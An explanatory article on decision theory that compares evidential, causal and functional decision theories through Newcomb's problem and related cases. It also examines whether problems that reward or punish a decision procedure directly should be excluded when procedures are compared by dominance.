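# Dominance between decision procedures and the exclusion of problems that reward or punish a procedure directly

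## How one decision procedure is compared with another

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Most of its arguments concern single choices, but some compare whole decision procedures by their results. In such a comparison, two agents using different procedures face the same set of problems. One procedure dominates the other if the agent using it never earns less and sometimes earns more. How good a reason this is to prefer the dominant procedure depends on which problems are in the set, since anyone can invent a problem that rewards agents for using the worse procedure.

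A decision problem describes the acts open to an agent, the possible outcomes, the utility of each outcome (a number for how much the agent wants it), and how the outcomes depend on the agent. A decision procedure is a rule or algorithm that takes a decision problem and the agent's beliefs and returns an act. An outcome usually depends on what the agent does, but it can also depend on someone's forecast of what she will do, or on the procedure she uses.

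A decision problem is usually laid out as a table. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the rows are acts and the columns are states, the outside circumstances that determine which outcome each act leads to. The agent has a credence in each state, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities in its row, weighted by those credences. Suppose someone finds a mushroom, is 80% sure that it is edible, and values a good meal at +1, hunger at −1 and death at −100. Eating it has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2. Going hungry has a higher expected utility, −1, so she should leave the mushroom alone.

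### Act dominance and its proviso

Some decision problems can be solved without credences. One act dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in some state. This relation is called act dominance, and it seems indisputable as a guide to choice, because the agent loses nothing by taking the dominant act, whichever state is actual.

It can still go badly wrong. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a student who wonders whether to study for an exam, and a later chapter of the book, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, puts utilities on his options:

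| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 1 | −8 |
| Does not study | 5 | −2 |

Not studying scores higher in both columns, by 4 if the student passes and by 6 if he fails. But he is 90% confident of passing if he studies and 20% confident if he doesn't. The expected value of studying is therefore 1 × 0.9 − 8 × 0.1 = 0.1, and that of not studying is 5 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6. His mistake was to compare cells within a column, as if he could change rows and be sure of staying in the same column.

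*Why Take Both Boxes?*, by the philosophers Spencer and Wells, gives another example. An extortionist in a car park offers to leave a moviegoer's windshield alone for $10 and promises to smash it otherwise, and she has every reason to trust him. If the states are "windshield broken" and "windshield unbroken", refusing saves her $10 in each. But refusing is absurd, because a new windshield costs $1,000. Her choice determines which state she ends up in, so she should compare paying and having an unbroken windshield with refusing and having a broken one.

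The principle therefore applies only when the states do not depend on the acts. This independence could be logical, probabilistic or causal. The exam table already has logical independence, since all four combinations of act and state are possible, so that is clearly not enough. Probabilistic independence is stricter and requires that learning which act the agent performs not change the credence in any state. Causal independence requires instead that the act not influence which state obtains. Both fail in the exam case, because studying helps to cause a pass and is also evidence of one. The same is true of most ordinary decisions, so the choice between these two readings matters only when one kind of independence holds without the other.

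The choice between them is, as *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* has it, the choice between two theories. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the procedure of choosing the act whose performance would be evidence for the best expected outcome. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the procedure of choosing the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. The paper *Cheating Death in Damascus* has both as weighted sums over the states s, where u(a, s) is the utility of doing act a in state s:

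EDT: value of a = Σ P(s | a) · u(a, s)

CDT: value of a = Σ P(s | do(a)) · u(a, s)

P(s | a) is the ordinary conditional probability of the state given the act. The "do" in the second line comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It means setting the act directly in the agent's model of the world and updating only what lies causally downstream of it. Everything upstream stays fixed, including whatever made the agent likely to act that way. The entry on *Causal Decision Theory* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy motivates the distinction with a coin of unknown bias. A first toss of heads is evidence that the second will also land heads, but doesn't cause it to. A causal decision theorist holds that agents should choose acts for what they bring about and give no weight to good outcomes the acts merely indicate.

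### Newcomb's problem

The case that separates the two readings came from the physicist William Newcomb. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it at a cocktail party and published an article on it in 1969. The article set off what the *Journal of Philosophy* called "Newcombmania".

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) presents Newcomb's problem as follows. An agent stands before two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor, a party who forecasts the agent's act and sets the payoffs accordingly, has already made her forecast and left. She put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would one-box. Her forecasts are right 99% of the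 time, and the agent knows all of this. Dollars stand for utility throughout.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An EDT agent treats her own choice as evidence about the forecast. If she one-boxes, the box is 99% likely to be full; if she two-boxes, 1% likely. Her sums are:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

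Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print $999,000 for the first figure when they discuss EDT, but give the right number a few pages later.) At these stakes, one-boxing has the higher evidential value whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, which is far below the accuracy assumed here. This comparison requires that the agent not be certain beforehand of what she will do. Conditioning on an act of probability zero is undefined, so an agent already sure that she will two-box can't calculate an evidential value for one-boxing.

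A CDT agent reasons that the box is already full or already empty and that nothing she does now can change which. Let p be her probability that it is full. Because her act has no influence on the contents, p is the same in both sums:

One box: p × $1,000,000

Two boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out exactly $1,000 ahead of one-boxing whatever p is, and Spencer and Wells prove the general result. The argument is act dominance again, with the proviso read causally. If the proviso is read probabilistically, it fails, and the table above supports its conclusion no better than the student's table does.

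Now suppose that the CDT agent knows herself well. She expects to two-box and expects the predictor to have foreseen it, so she puts p at about 0.01. She then values one-boxing at $10,000 and two-boxing at $11,000. The EDT agent also values two-boxing at $11,000, but values one-boxing at $980,000 more than the CDT agent does. They therefore disagree only about how to imagine the act that the CDT agent doesn't take.

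### Functional decision theory, its relatives, and policies

An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision function wherever that function is computed. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two working calculators. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, so will the other, though neither affects the other. When the agent considers taking both boxes, she therefore imagines her decision function giving that answer both in her own head and in the predictor's model. She calculates an expected $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, so she takes one. In the formula, the "do" applies to the output of the decision function instead of the physical act.

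Those are EDT's numbers, so it is worth seeing where the two part. In the smoking lesion problem, an arterial lesion causes people both to love smoking and to develop a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. An EDT agent abstains, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. A CDT agent smokes. So does an FDT agent, since a lesion, unlike a predictor, contains no model of her reasoning and would be there or not whatever her decision function returned. (Some defenders of EDT hold that a careful EDT agent would smoke too, because her craving has already told her whatever the act could, but the simple version abstains.)

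Unlike the other two, FDT requires the agent to have a map of which things in the world vary with the output of her decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a general method for constructing this map, and they supply it with each problem. That is easy for Newcomb's problem, but the lack of a general method would be a serious gap if the aim were to build an agent that acts on its own.

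Two theories related to FDT often appear in the same literature. Timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky's 2010 forerunner of FDT, is built on the same idea of choosing the output of a computation. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai first described on the forum LessWrong, is the procedure of choosing the policy that looks best before any observation and then following it.

A policy specifies an act for each possible observation. The forum's entry on UDT gives a small example of why an agent might choose between policies instead of acts. Someone flips a coin, shows it to the agent and offers her $10 or $20. He also simulates what she would have said had the coin landed the other way, and pays her nothing if the two answers differ. Always taking $20 earns $20, always taking $10 earns $10, and the two policies that vary with the coin earn nothing, so an agent who compares policies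 easily picks the first. An agent who chooses her answers to heads and tails separately can get stuck on $10, because if one answer is $10, the best other answer is also $10. Dai's first version of UDT had this fault. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a form of FDT that chooses between policies, though this makes no difference in Newcomb's problem.

### Procedure dominance

All this compares acts within one problem. To compare procedures, write U(D, P) for the expected utility of an agent who uses procedure D in problem P, and let C be a class of problems. Then D dominates D′ over C if

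U(D, P) ≥ U(D′, P) for every P in C, and U(D, P) > U(D′, P) for some P in C.

Dominance between procedures has the same structure as dominance between acts, with procedures as the rows and problems as the columns. Yudkowsky and Soares take the value in each cell, U(D, P), to be what an agent using procedure D would earn on average if she faced problem P repeatedly. It can't be the value that the agent herself computes, because each procedure would then be judged by its own standard. They also require that her beliefs about the problem be accurate, so that a bad result counts against her procedure and not her information. For the lesion problem, suppose that users of all three procedures are equally likely to have the lesion, and let v be the value of their chance of escaping cancer.

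| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | $11,000 | v + $1,000 |
| EDT | $990,000 | v |
| FDT | $990,000 | v + $1,000 |

Over the class made up of these two problems, FDT dominates both CDT and EDT. Neither CDT nor EDT dominates the other, since each does better than the other in one problem. A procedure can be dominated even if it never picks a dominated act. On the causal reading of the proviso, a CDT agent never picks such an act, yet CDT earns $979,000 less than either FDT or EDT in Newcomb's problem.

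Dominance requires more than a higher average. If the two problems are equally common, EDT earns an average of $489,000 more per problem than CDT, but it doesn't dominate CDT because it earns $1,000 less in the second column. If Newcomb's problem makes up less than one case in 980, CDT has a higher average than EDT. FDT has a higher average than either in any mix that includes both problems. Dominance is attractive because it doesn't require us to say how often each problem comes up, which has no obvious answer when one of them involves a near-infallible predictor. Some people still defend averaging. However much D earns in other problems, it doesn't dominate D′ if it earns even a dollar less in one.

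Whether one procedure dominates another therefore depends on the choice of C. EDT dominates CDT if C contains only Newcomb's problem, and CDT dominates EDT if it contains only the lesion problem. If C contains only problems in which the agent's act is correlated with nothing except what it causes, all three procedures return the same act and none dominates. Dominance is also easy to achieve over a small class. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a person could outdo both CDT and EDT by switching between them at the right times, and this mixed strategy ties with FDT over the two problems in the table.

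A dominance result over a larger class of problems C means more but is harder to establish. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT appears to do at least as well as CDT and EDT in every fair problem, meaning one in which the payoff depends on what the agent does or would do and not on the procedure behind it. They count Newcomb's problem as fair, which many causal decision theorists deny. They do not extend the claim to all problems, because in some a mind reader gives $1,000,000 to anyone who follows EDT.

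## A prize paid only to users of one procedure

A mind reader who pays people for following EDT could as easily pay them for following a silly rule. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet under some fixed way of writing the options down. An agent who used it would usually do badly. She would eat the doubtful mushroom because "eat" comes before "go hungry". Her choices would also change with the wording. In Newcomb's problem, she takes both boxes if the options are "both boxes" and "one box", but takes only the opaque box, leaving the $1,000, if they are "opaque box" and "two boxes".

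Suppose the agent must press one of two buttons, Left or Right, and a reliable mind reader pays $1,000,000 to exactly those agents who use the alphabetical rule.

| | Presses Left | Presses Right |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the alphabetical rule | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Uses any other procedure | $0 | $0 |

CDT, EDT and FDT agents who have heard about the prize can all press Left, but doing so gets them nothing, because the mind reader awards the prize for the reasoning behind the press rather than the press itself.

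Yudkowsky had already used a version of this case in *Newcomb’s Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008). In his version, a superbeing rewards people for choosing the last option in alphabetical order, but gives nothing to anyone who chooses the same option for a different reason. He also imagined a being who rewards carriers of a particular gene, whatever they choose. By his test, a rational agent might envy another person's genes but should never envy her mere choices, since the agent could make the same choices. A loser in the button problem can copy the winner's choice and still lose, so she envies something more like a gene than a choice.

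### The Discrimination problem

The 2012 LessWrong post *Problematic Problems for TDT* replaces the prize with a penalty and applies it to a serious procedure, TDT. In its "Discrimination" problem, the agent faces the usual two boxes, and box A always holds $1,000. A predictor called Omega leaves box B empty if it detects that the agent is running TDT, and otherwise puts $1,000,000 in it.

| | Takes only box B | Takes both boxes |
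|---|---|---|
| Runs TDT | $0 | $1,000 |
| Runs anything else | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

Here the choice does affect the payoff, but only by $1,000. Unlike in Newcomb's problem, the contents of box B depend on which decision function the agent runs, not on what it returns, so a TDT agent has no reason to leave box A. She takes both boxes and gets $1,000, while a CDT agent makes the same choice and gets $1,001,000.

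### Why no procedure dominates over every problem

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from problems like these that no theory can outperform all others in all settings. They don't spell out a proof, but one is easy to give.

1. Take any procedure D, and any rival D′ that a mind reader can tell apart from D.
2. Let P be the following problem. The agent presses Left or Right, and the mind reader pays her $1,000,000 if she uses D′ and nothing if she uses D.
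3. An agent who uses D gets $0 if she presses Left, $0 if she presses Right and $0 if she flips a coin. So U(D, P) = $0. By the same reasoning, U(D′, P) = $1,000,000.
4. The class of all problems contains P, where D earns less than D′. So D does not dominate D′ over that class.
5. The argument used no fact about D and D′ except that the mind reader can tell them apart. It therefore works for every such pair, and no procedure dominates all others over all problems.

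The proof in fact shows that, over the class of all problems, no procedure dominates any rival that can be distinguished from it. Nothing dominates alphabetical decision theory or "always jump off the nearest cliff", a rule that a LessWrong commenter once imagined. The proof still works if the prize is one dollar, and if the D agent knows everything about the problem.

The proof assumes that the mind reader looks before the agent can change her decision procedure. If the agent has time to replace D with D′ first, replacing it is an act that earns $1,000,000, and she faces a different problem.

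Two procedures can also be distinguishable without ever choosing differently. Suppose that two programs return the same act in every decision problem but have different code. A mind reader who can read the code can pay users of either program and not the other. Neither program then does at least as well as the other in every problem, so this kind of comparison doesn't measure how well the programs choose.

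### Reasons to leave such problems out

Excluding problems that directly reward or punish a procedure blocks this proof, but not the diagonal constructions, which reward no one for the procedure she uses. The exclusion needs a better justification than blocking the proof, since anyone can protect a favourite theory by excluding the problems on which it does badly.

The simplest justification for excluding such problems is that no choice open to the losing agent would close the gap between her and the winner. A commenter on a critique of FDT defended the theory by arguing that it can improve an agent's decisions but can't change which theory she started with. The commenter concluded that no decision theory can solve such a problem, so it hardly counts against FDT. That is slightly overstated, because users of the favoured procedure solve the problem automatically. The losing agent may also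 have a real choice to make. In Discrimination, the TDT agent's choice is worth $1,000, though it can't close the gap.

Yudkowsky and Soares draw a related contrast between having no control over one's procedure and having no control over one's act. They are right within the problem, but outside it people do change their minds after reading about decision theory, and programmers decide which procedure to install.

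A better argument for the exclusion uses a case from the philosopher Richard Chappell, who devised it for another purpose. In *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* (2010), he imagined a demon who scans people's brains and tortures anyone whose rational capacities exceed some minimal level. Whatever the correct account of rationality is, this demon tortures the people who meet its standard. If losing to the demon counted against a procedure, we could reject the correct procedure before knowing what it was. That can't be right, so some losses must be irrelevant to how well an agent chooses.

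Chappell was attacking Yudkowsky's advice to look first at which agents end up with the most money and then infer from them what is reasonable. He argued that if outsiders can reward a disposition directly, the money doesn't show that the resulting acts are reasonable. He had drawn the underlying distinction a year earlier, in *Desirable vs. Rationality-Enhancing Dispositions* (2009). A disposition is "desirable" if having it yields high expected value, all things considered. It is "rationality-enhancing" if the acts it tends to produce have high expected value. The alphabetical prize makes an alphabetical disposition desirable but doesn't improve the acts that disposition leads to.

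Excluding direct rewards only partly answers Chappell, who also adapted a story from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, Tom has an obvious disposition to carry out his threats at any cost. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines his shoes. Joe obeys, then takes a pill that gives him an equally obvious disposition to ignore threats. Tom sees this and leaves him alone, until one day a mental glitch makes Tom threaten him again. Joe ignores the threat and they both die. Arguing against David Gauthier, who had defended acting on advantageous dispositions, Parfit (2001) held that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it.

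A commenter on Chappell's post dismissed the demon as a kind of failure "that we don't care about", because TDT and UDT are meant for worlds where outcomes depend on what an agent would do, not on why. This answers the demon case, but Tom responds only to what Joe would do, so his case is still a fair problem and Parfit's objection still stands.

A third reason is symmetry. If we swap the names in problem P, the mind reader pays for D and not for D′. Each procedure then earns $1,000,000 in one problem and nothing in the other. Someone who compared averages and gave the two problems equal weight could keep both, because their effects would cancel. Dominance doesn't weigh problems against each other, so with both included, neither procedure can dominate the other, however they do elsewhere. Removing both problems favours neither procedure and lets us compare them on the remaining problems.

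Mirror images are harder to find when the payoff isn't simply a reward for using a procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares describe someone who keeps a copy of Fiona, their FDT agent, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses this game, while Carl, their CDT agent, might win. Yudkowsky and Soares would like to compare her result with Carl's in the game "act differently from Carl". But they know of no general way to turn a problem unfair to one procedure into a matching problem unfair to another, and they aren't sure that a match always exists.

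### Objections to the exclusion

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and later published his complaints in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). One of his complaints was that "fair" has no neutral meaning. If a payoff "depends on" behaviour whenever the behaviour is evidence for it, EDT will often beat FDT in fair problems. Causal decision theorists will add that the payoff in Newcomb's problem also depends on the contents of the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz could vaguely see a reading on which FDT does better in many fair problems, but he thought that reading was "tailored to FDT". Will MacAskill, another philosopher, wrote in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that it is "a pretty weak argument" to claim that FDT does better in a class of problems that one can neither define nor show to be interesting.

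The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) made the same point in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. If a defender of FDT can restrict the claim to utility that results from the agent's decision algorithm, then a defender of CDT can restrict hers to utility that acts cause, and a defender of EDT can restrict hers to utility that acts are evidence for. Each theory then does best by its own measure.

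This is a serious problem for the claim that FDT wins, but a much smaller one for excluding the alphabetical prize. Pressing Left doesn't cause the mind reader to pay. For an agent who knows how she decides, it isn't evidence of payment either, and the payment doesn't vary with the output of her decision function. An EDT agent who was unsure about her own procedure might press Left because doing so would be evidence that she was an alphabetiser, but she still wouldn't be paid. So causal, evidential and functional decision theorists can all exclude the problem by their own standards. They disagree over cases like Newcomb's, where the payoff depends on behaviour in one sense but not in another.

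Another objection is that some people treat agents according to how they think. Schwarz imagined someone who gives FDT agents a choice between bad and worse options but offers CDT agents great ones. He said that an engineer who expected this would be wise not to build an FDT agent. Yudkowsky and Soares had argued that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. MacAskill answered that in a world where people burn FDT's followers at the stake, he would hope that she followed anything else. Bentham's Bulldog thought that the actual world is already an example, because academic philosophers think people who adopt FDT are silly, which makes the adopters sad. He also imagined a government that tortures everyone who believes FDT is correct.

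Some of these examples don't punish a procedure directly. The torture law punishes a belief, and someone could follow FDT all her life without having heard of the theory. The philosophers scorn people for what they say, so an FDT agent could avoid their scorn by keeping quiet, which means that her payoff depends on how she acts. Somebody who wanted to reward or punish strictly by procedure would have to inspect the agent's workings, as one could inspect a program's source code. A commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* accepted that real tests of this kind could matter but wasn't sure that there were any.

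If there are, the engineer should take them into account. MacAskill's criticism goes further and rests on the distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. In chess, checkmate determines who wins, but a player who wants to win relies on other rules, such as not bringing the queen out too early. MacAskill argued that CDT and EDT are criteria for judging acts. The procedure that would earn an agent the most over her lifetime depends on what the world is like, and is probably a collection of rough heuristics rather than CDT, EDT or FDT.

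This makes the exclusion look awkward whether the question is which act is right or which procedure to have. The first question doesn't obviously require comparing earnings, and the second requires counting all of them, including any prize for having the procedure. The exclusion makes sense only for the narrower question of whose choices earn more when agents who behave alike are treated alike. That question is worth asking, but its answer can't show that a daughter would be better off with FDT, because that also depends on how the people around her treat FDT's users.

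Vladimir Nesov objected to any restriction on which problems may be put before an agent. In a discussion on LessWrong, another participant wanted to admit only problems that respond to an agent's strategy, and dismissed as "stupid" a problem in which the agent gets a dollar if and only if the source code of her decision theory is a prime number. Nesov argued that whoever builds an agent settles how it will fare in every situation, fair or unfair, plausible or ridiculous, and that only the agent's own preferences can justify ignoring a fact about the world. A reply in the same exchange pointed out that the prime-number problem isn't hard to handle, because the outcome is the same for every act and the agent can correctly conclude that it doesn't matter what she does.

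Nesov's view seems right for an agent deliberating, or for someone building one, since neither can make a situation go away by calling it unfair. But if every situation counts, the proof against dominance applies, and the builder will have to weigh situations by how likely and how important they are. Excluding unfair situations is a condition for comparing procedures by dominance, and an agent may still face those situations.

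### What this agent could have won

It may be possible to keep these problems in the class and measure success differently. Another commenter on the 2012 post imagined a version of Newcomb's problem in which a CDT agent gets $1 billion just for showing up. If the predictor never errs, the CDT agent, who takes both boxes, leaves with $1,000,001,000, and a TDT agent, who takes one, leaves with $1,000,000. The TDT agent can't match that total, but she still has to choose correctly to get $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. The commenter wrote that in unfair problems, "winning as much as possible" is different from "winning the most out of all possible agents".

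The first of these can be written down. Let V(D, a) be what an agent who uses D would get in a given problem if she did a. Her shortfall is the difference between the most she could have got and what she does get:

shortfall of D in P = max over a of V(D, a) − U(D, P)

In Discrimination, the TDT agent gets $1,000, the most she could have got, so her shortfall is zero. The CDT agent's shortfall is also zero, although she leaves $1,000,000 richer. In the button problem, every procedure has a shortfall of zero. Direct rewards raise or lower every payoff in an agent's row by the same amount, so they cancel when the shortfall is calculated. A comparison of shortfalls could therefore include every problem in which a mind reader pays agents for using a particular procedure, and the proof above would no longer work.

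V(D, a) has to cover acts that D never returns. This is harmless for the buttons, since everyone agrees on what pressing the other one would have brought, but it causes a difficulty for the CDT agent with her billion. A functional decision theorist will say that the box would have been full if she had taken only that one, so she fell short by $999,000. A causal decision theorist will say that the box was empty whatever she did, so taking it alone would have cost her $1,000 and her shortfall is zero.

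## Whether Newcomb's problem punishes a choice or a procedure

Whether Newcomb's problem is fair depends on who is right in the same disagreement. If the functional decision theorist is right about what the CDT agent could have won, the agent's low winnings count against her procedure. If the causal decision theorist is right, she is more like the TDT agent in Discrimination, who wins little because of the program she runs.

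### Action-determined, decision-determined and fair problems

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) distinguished punishing a choice from punishing a procedure by restricting what a problem's "mechanism" may mention about the agent. The mechanism is the step-by-step account of how each agent gets her payoff, and it may include coin tosses and any facts about the outside world.

- In an action-determined problem, the mechanism mentions nothing about the agent except acts she has already performed.
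- In a decision-determined problem, it mentions nothing about her except her "decision-type", which is the act she chooses in some decision that she definitely faces, earlier or later in the problem.

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the box at 7 a.m. according to which boxes the agent will take at 8 a.m. The rule for filling the box refers to an act she has not yet performed, so the problem is decision-determined but not action-determined. If the predictor filled the box only after the agent chose, the problem would be action-determined, and followers of all the theories would take one box. Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, because the rules of a decision-determined problem may refer to what the agent does at any time, including what she has already done.

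Yudkowsky put the restriction on the mechanism because people who make the same choice can get the same payoff by accident. Suppose vaccine A makes everyone sick for a week, while vaccine B makes people with one genotype sick for a month and everyone else sick for a day. If only people with that genotype have tried B, everyone who made the same choice will have been sick for the same length of time. B's effect still depends on genotype, and anyone without that genotype who knows the facts would be foolish to choose A.

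This test excludes some familiar cases. In a footnote to his 1969 article, Nozick had the predictor leave the opaque box empty for anyone she expects to decide by tossing a coin. Someone who takes one box because of a coin toss then does worse than someone who takes one box after thinking about it, so the original Newcomb's problem isn't decision-determined. Yudkowsky assumes instead that the predictor forecasts all agents equally well, however they decide. On a strict reading, the smoking lesion problem also fails the test, because the cancer depends on a lesion inside the agent and not on anything the agent decides. This is awkward because FDT was supposed to beat EDT on that problem. It passes the test only if the lesion counts as an external chance event that is equally likely for users of every procedure.

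Yudkowsky argued that no agent can outperform a CDT agent on action-determined problems. For the wider class of problems, in which an agent's expected utility depends only on its decision-type, he invented an agent called Gloria. Let f(d) be the expected utility that decision-type d leads to, which is the same for all agents. Gloria knows f and chooses the decision-type d* with the highest value. Since f(d) ≤ f(d*) for any other agent's decision-type d, Gloria never does worse than anyone, and in Newcomb's problem she does better than the CDT agent. This follows almost immediately from the definition of the class, and it applies only to problems that Gloria fully understands. Yudkowsky didn't claim to have shown that she is rational.

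Some object that problems like Newcomb's are arbitrary. People make decisions in order to bring things about, they argue, so a problem in which decisions have other effects is no better than one that pays people for believing that the sky is green. Yudkowsky replied with Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a traveller is stranded in the desert without cash. A selfish driver who reads faces well will spend $20 on rescuing her only if he expects her to pay him $100 afterwards. A CDT agent who is already safe at home has no reason to pay, so the driver leaves her behind, as he would anyone he expected not to pay, whatever their decision procedure.

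The driver doesn't have to be good at telling who would pay. Suppose that survival is worth $1,000,000 and the payment is $100. Let p₁ be the chance of rescue for someone who would pay and p₀ the chance for someone who wouldn't. The payer expects p₁ × $999,900 and the non-payer expects p₀ × $1,000,000, so the payer does better if p₁ exceeds p₀ by more than one in ten thousand. But Yudkowsky admits that the real-life case isn't strictly decision-determined either, because the driver's judgment can also depend on how easily someone blushes or on whether they wrongly believe that they would pay. He calls such cases "decision-contaminated".

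In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares used a looser condition, requiring that the agent's beliefs be accurate and that the outcome depend only on her behaviour in the dilemma at hand. An agent who is unsure what the box holds can still have accurate beliefs, as long as she is right about the predictor's 99% record. The accuracy requirement excludes a problem in which someone falsely tells her that the predictor guesses at random. The behaviour requirement excludes the alphabetical prize and Discrimination, but allows payoffs based on forecasts of behaviour. The words "in the dilemma at hand" exclude a mind reader who pays people for being disposed to two-box in some other problem. According to Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, the manuscript he refereed had the phrase "actual and counterfactual behavior". That wording makes it explicit that a payoff may depend on what the agent would have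 done if she had seen something else. Yudkowsky and Soares present their condition as an informal notion that still needs formalising.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers argue that two-boxers must be doing something wrong, because one-boxers leave with a million dollars and two-boxers leave with a thousand. Allan Gibbard and William Harper replied in 1978 that if a good predictor richly rewards predicted irrationality, "irrationality will be richly rewarded". David Lewis agreed in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), arguing that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million to be had when they chose.

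Lewis found that one-boxers need not accept that a predictor can reward irrationality, whatever rationality turns out to be, though he had hoped they could at least agree on that. Suppose the predictor instead announces that he will leave a million if and only if he expects the agent to make the choice that EDT condemns. Let m₁ be her credence that the million is there given that she takes one box, and m₂ her credence given that she takes both. The sure $1,000 is worth a thousandth of the million, so EDT condemns one-boxing exactly when m₁ < m₂ + 0.001.

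1. If EDT condemns one-boxing, the predictor rewards one-boxing. Then m₁ is close to 1 and m₂ is close to 0, so EDT doesn't condemn it.
2. If EDT condemns two-boxing, the predictor rewards two-boxing. Then m₁ is close to 0 and m₂ is close to 1, so EDT doesn't condemn that either.
3. If the two choices tie, the predictor never leaves a million. Then m₁ and m₂ are both close to 0, and two-boxing is better by $1,000, so they don't tie.

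The announcement is therefore impossible to carry out. Some people suggested to Lewis that case 1 remains possible if the agent is already certain that she will take both boxes, which leaves m₁ undefined. He answered that someone who is certain of what she will do is no longer deliberating. A mind reader can still fine people for using EDT, since no act avoids that fine. But nobody can openly offer a large enough reward for an act that EDT rules out, because the offer makes EDT recommend the act. Such an offer can be made for an act that CDT rules out, and Newcomb's predictor makes one. Lewis called the result a standoff, in which each side can consistently keep its view of the money.

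Yudkowsky and Soares object that the charge that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality assumes what it should prove. The charge can explain why a rule already known to be bad, such as the alphabetical rule, succeeds, but it can't be the whole case against a new theory when the dispute is over whether one-boxing is irrational.

The philosopher James Joyce gave the causalist answer its best-known form in a 1999 book that Yudkowsky quotes at length. In Joyce's version of the problem, a psychologist offers people $1,000 on Monday. The previous Friday, he put $1,000,000 in the bank account of each person he expected to refuse. Irene refuses and has the $1,000,000, while Rachel accepts and gets only the $1,000.

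| | Refuses the $1,000 | Accepts the $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Irene, on Monday | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Rachel, on Monday | $0 | $1,000 |

Rachel can admit that she wishes she were like Irene. Joyce says she is wishing for Irene's options, the top row of the table, and would still accept the $1,000 if she had them. On this view, Rachel made the most of worse options than Irene's, and Irene needlessly gave up $1,000.

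Yudkowsky replies that Rachel wishes only to be someone who refuses, as anyone who refuses is, and not to have Irene's genes, upbringing or algorithm. He is repeating his earlier contrast between envying genes and envying choices. Joyce's table makes Irene's type look like a gene, while Yudkowsky treats it as a choice that the psychologist happened to foresee.

Ian Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, defends Joyce's side with a case where the rewarded trait is visible. In "Bluecomb", an observer fills the opaque box if he judges that the agent has blue eyes. Blue-eyed Blue takes one box and makes $1,000,000, and green-eyed Green takes both and makes $1,000. Blue is richer but chose badly, since taking both boxes would have added $1,000. Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor scans brains for some neural property E, which one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers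 tend to lack. He concludes that E plays the same role in Newcomb's problem as blue eyes do in Bluecomb, and that one-boxers get rich because they more often face a full box.

### What the predictor responds to

Functional decision theorists agree with Wells about Bluecomb. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, an FDT agent takes both boxes if she knows that the predictor relies only on eye colour, because her decision function doesn't affect her eye colour. These theorists deny that Newcomb's predictor works this way. Yudkowsky and Soares say that it "punishes two-boxers" rather than rational agents, and that anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box, whatever their reason.

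A CDT agent might object that her procedure fixes her choice, so punishing her choice also punishes her procedure. But varying the case separates the two. The choice can stay the same while the procedure changes, as when an alphabetiser takes one box because of how someone worded the options. The choice can also change under the same procedure. If taking both boxes carries a $2,000 fine, one-boxing is $1,000 better whatever the opaque box holds, so a CDT agent takes one box.

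| What is in the opaque box | CDT agent, usual stakes | CDT agent, with the fine | One-boxing alphabetiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor who goes by the choice | Nothing | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Mind reader who punishes CDT | Nothing | Nothing | $1,000,000 |
| Observer who goes by eye colour | Depends on her eyes | Depends on her eyes | Depends on her eyes |

Punishing a choice differs from punishing a procedure, since punishment for a choice stops when the choice changes. But the top two rows of the table agree in the first column, which is Newcomb's problem. A CDT agent facing the usual stakes can't take one box and still be following CDT.

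That an agent couldn't have chosen differently and still followed her procedure is a poor excuse, because it would cover every mistake. The alphabetiser who ate the doubtful mushroom couldn't have gone hungry and still been an alphabetiser. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an agent in a deterministic world can perform only one act, yet causal decision theorists still advise her to imagine performing others. If that is legitimate, Yudkowsky and Soares see no principled objection to imagining that her decision function returns a different output.

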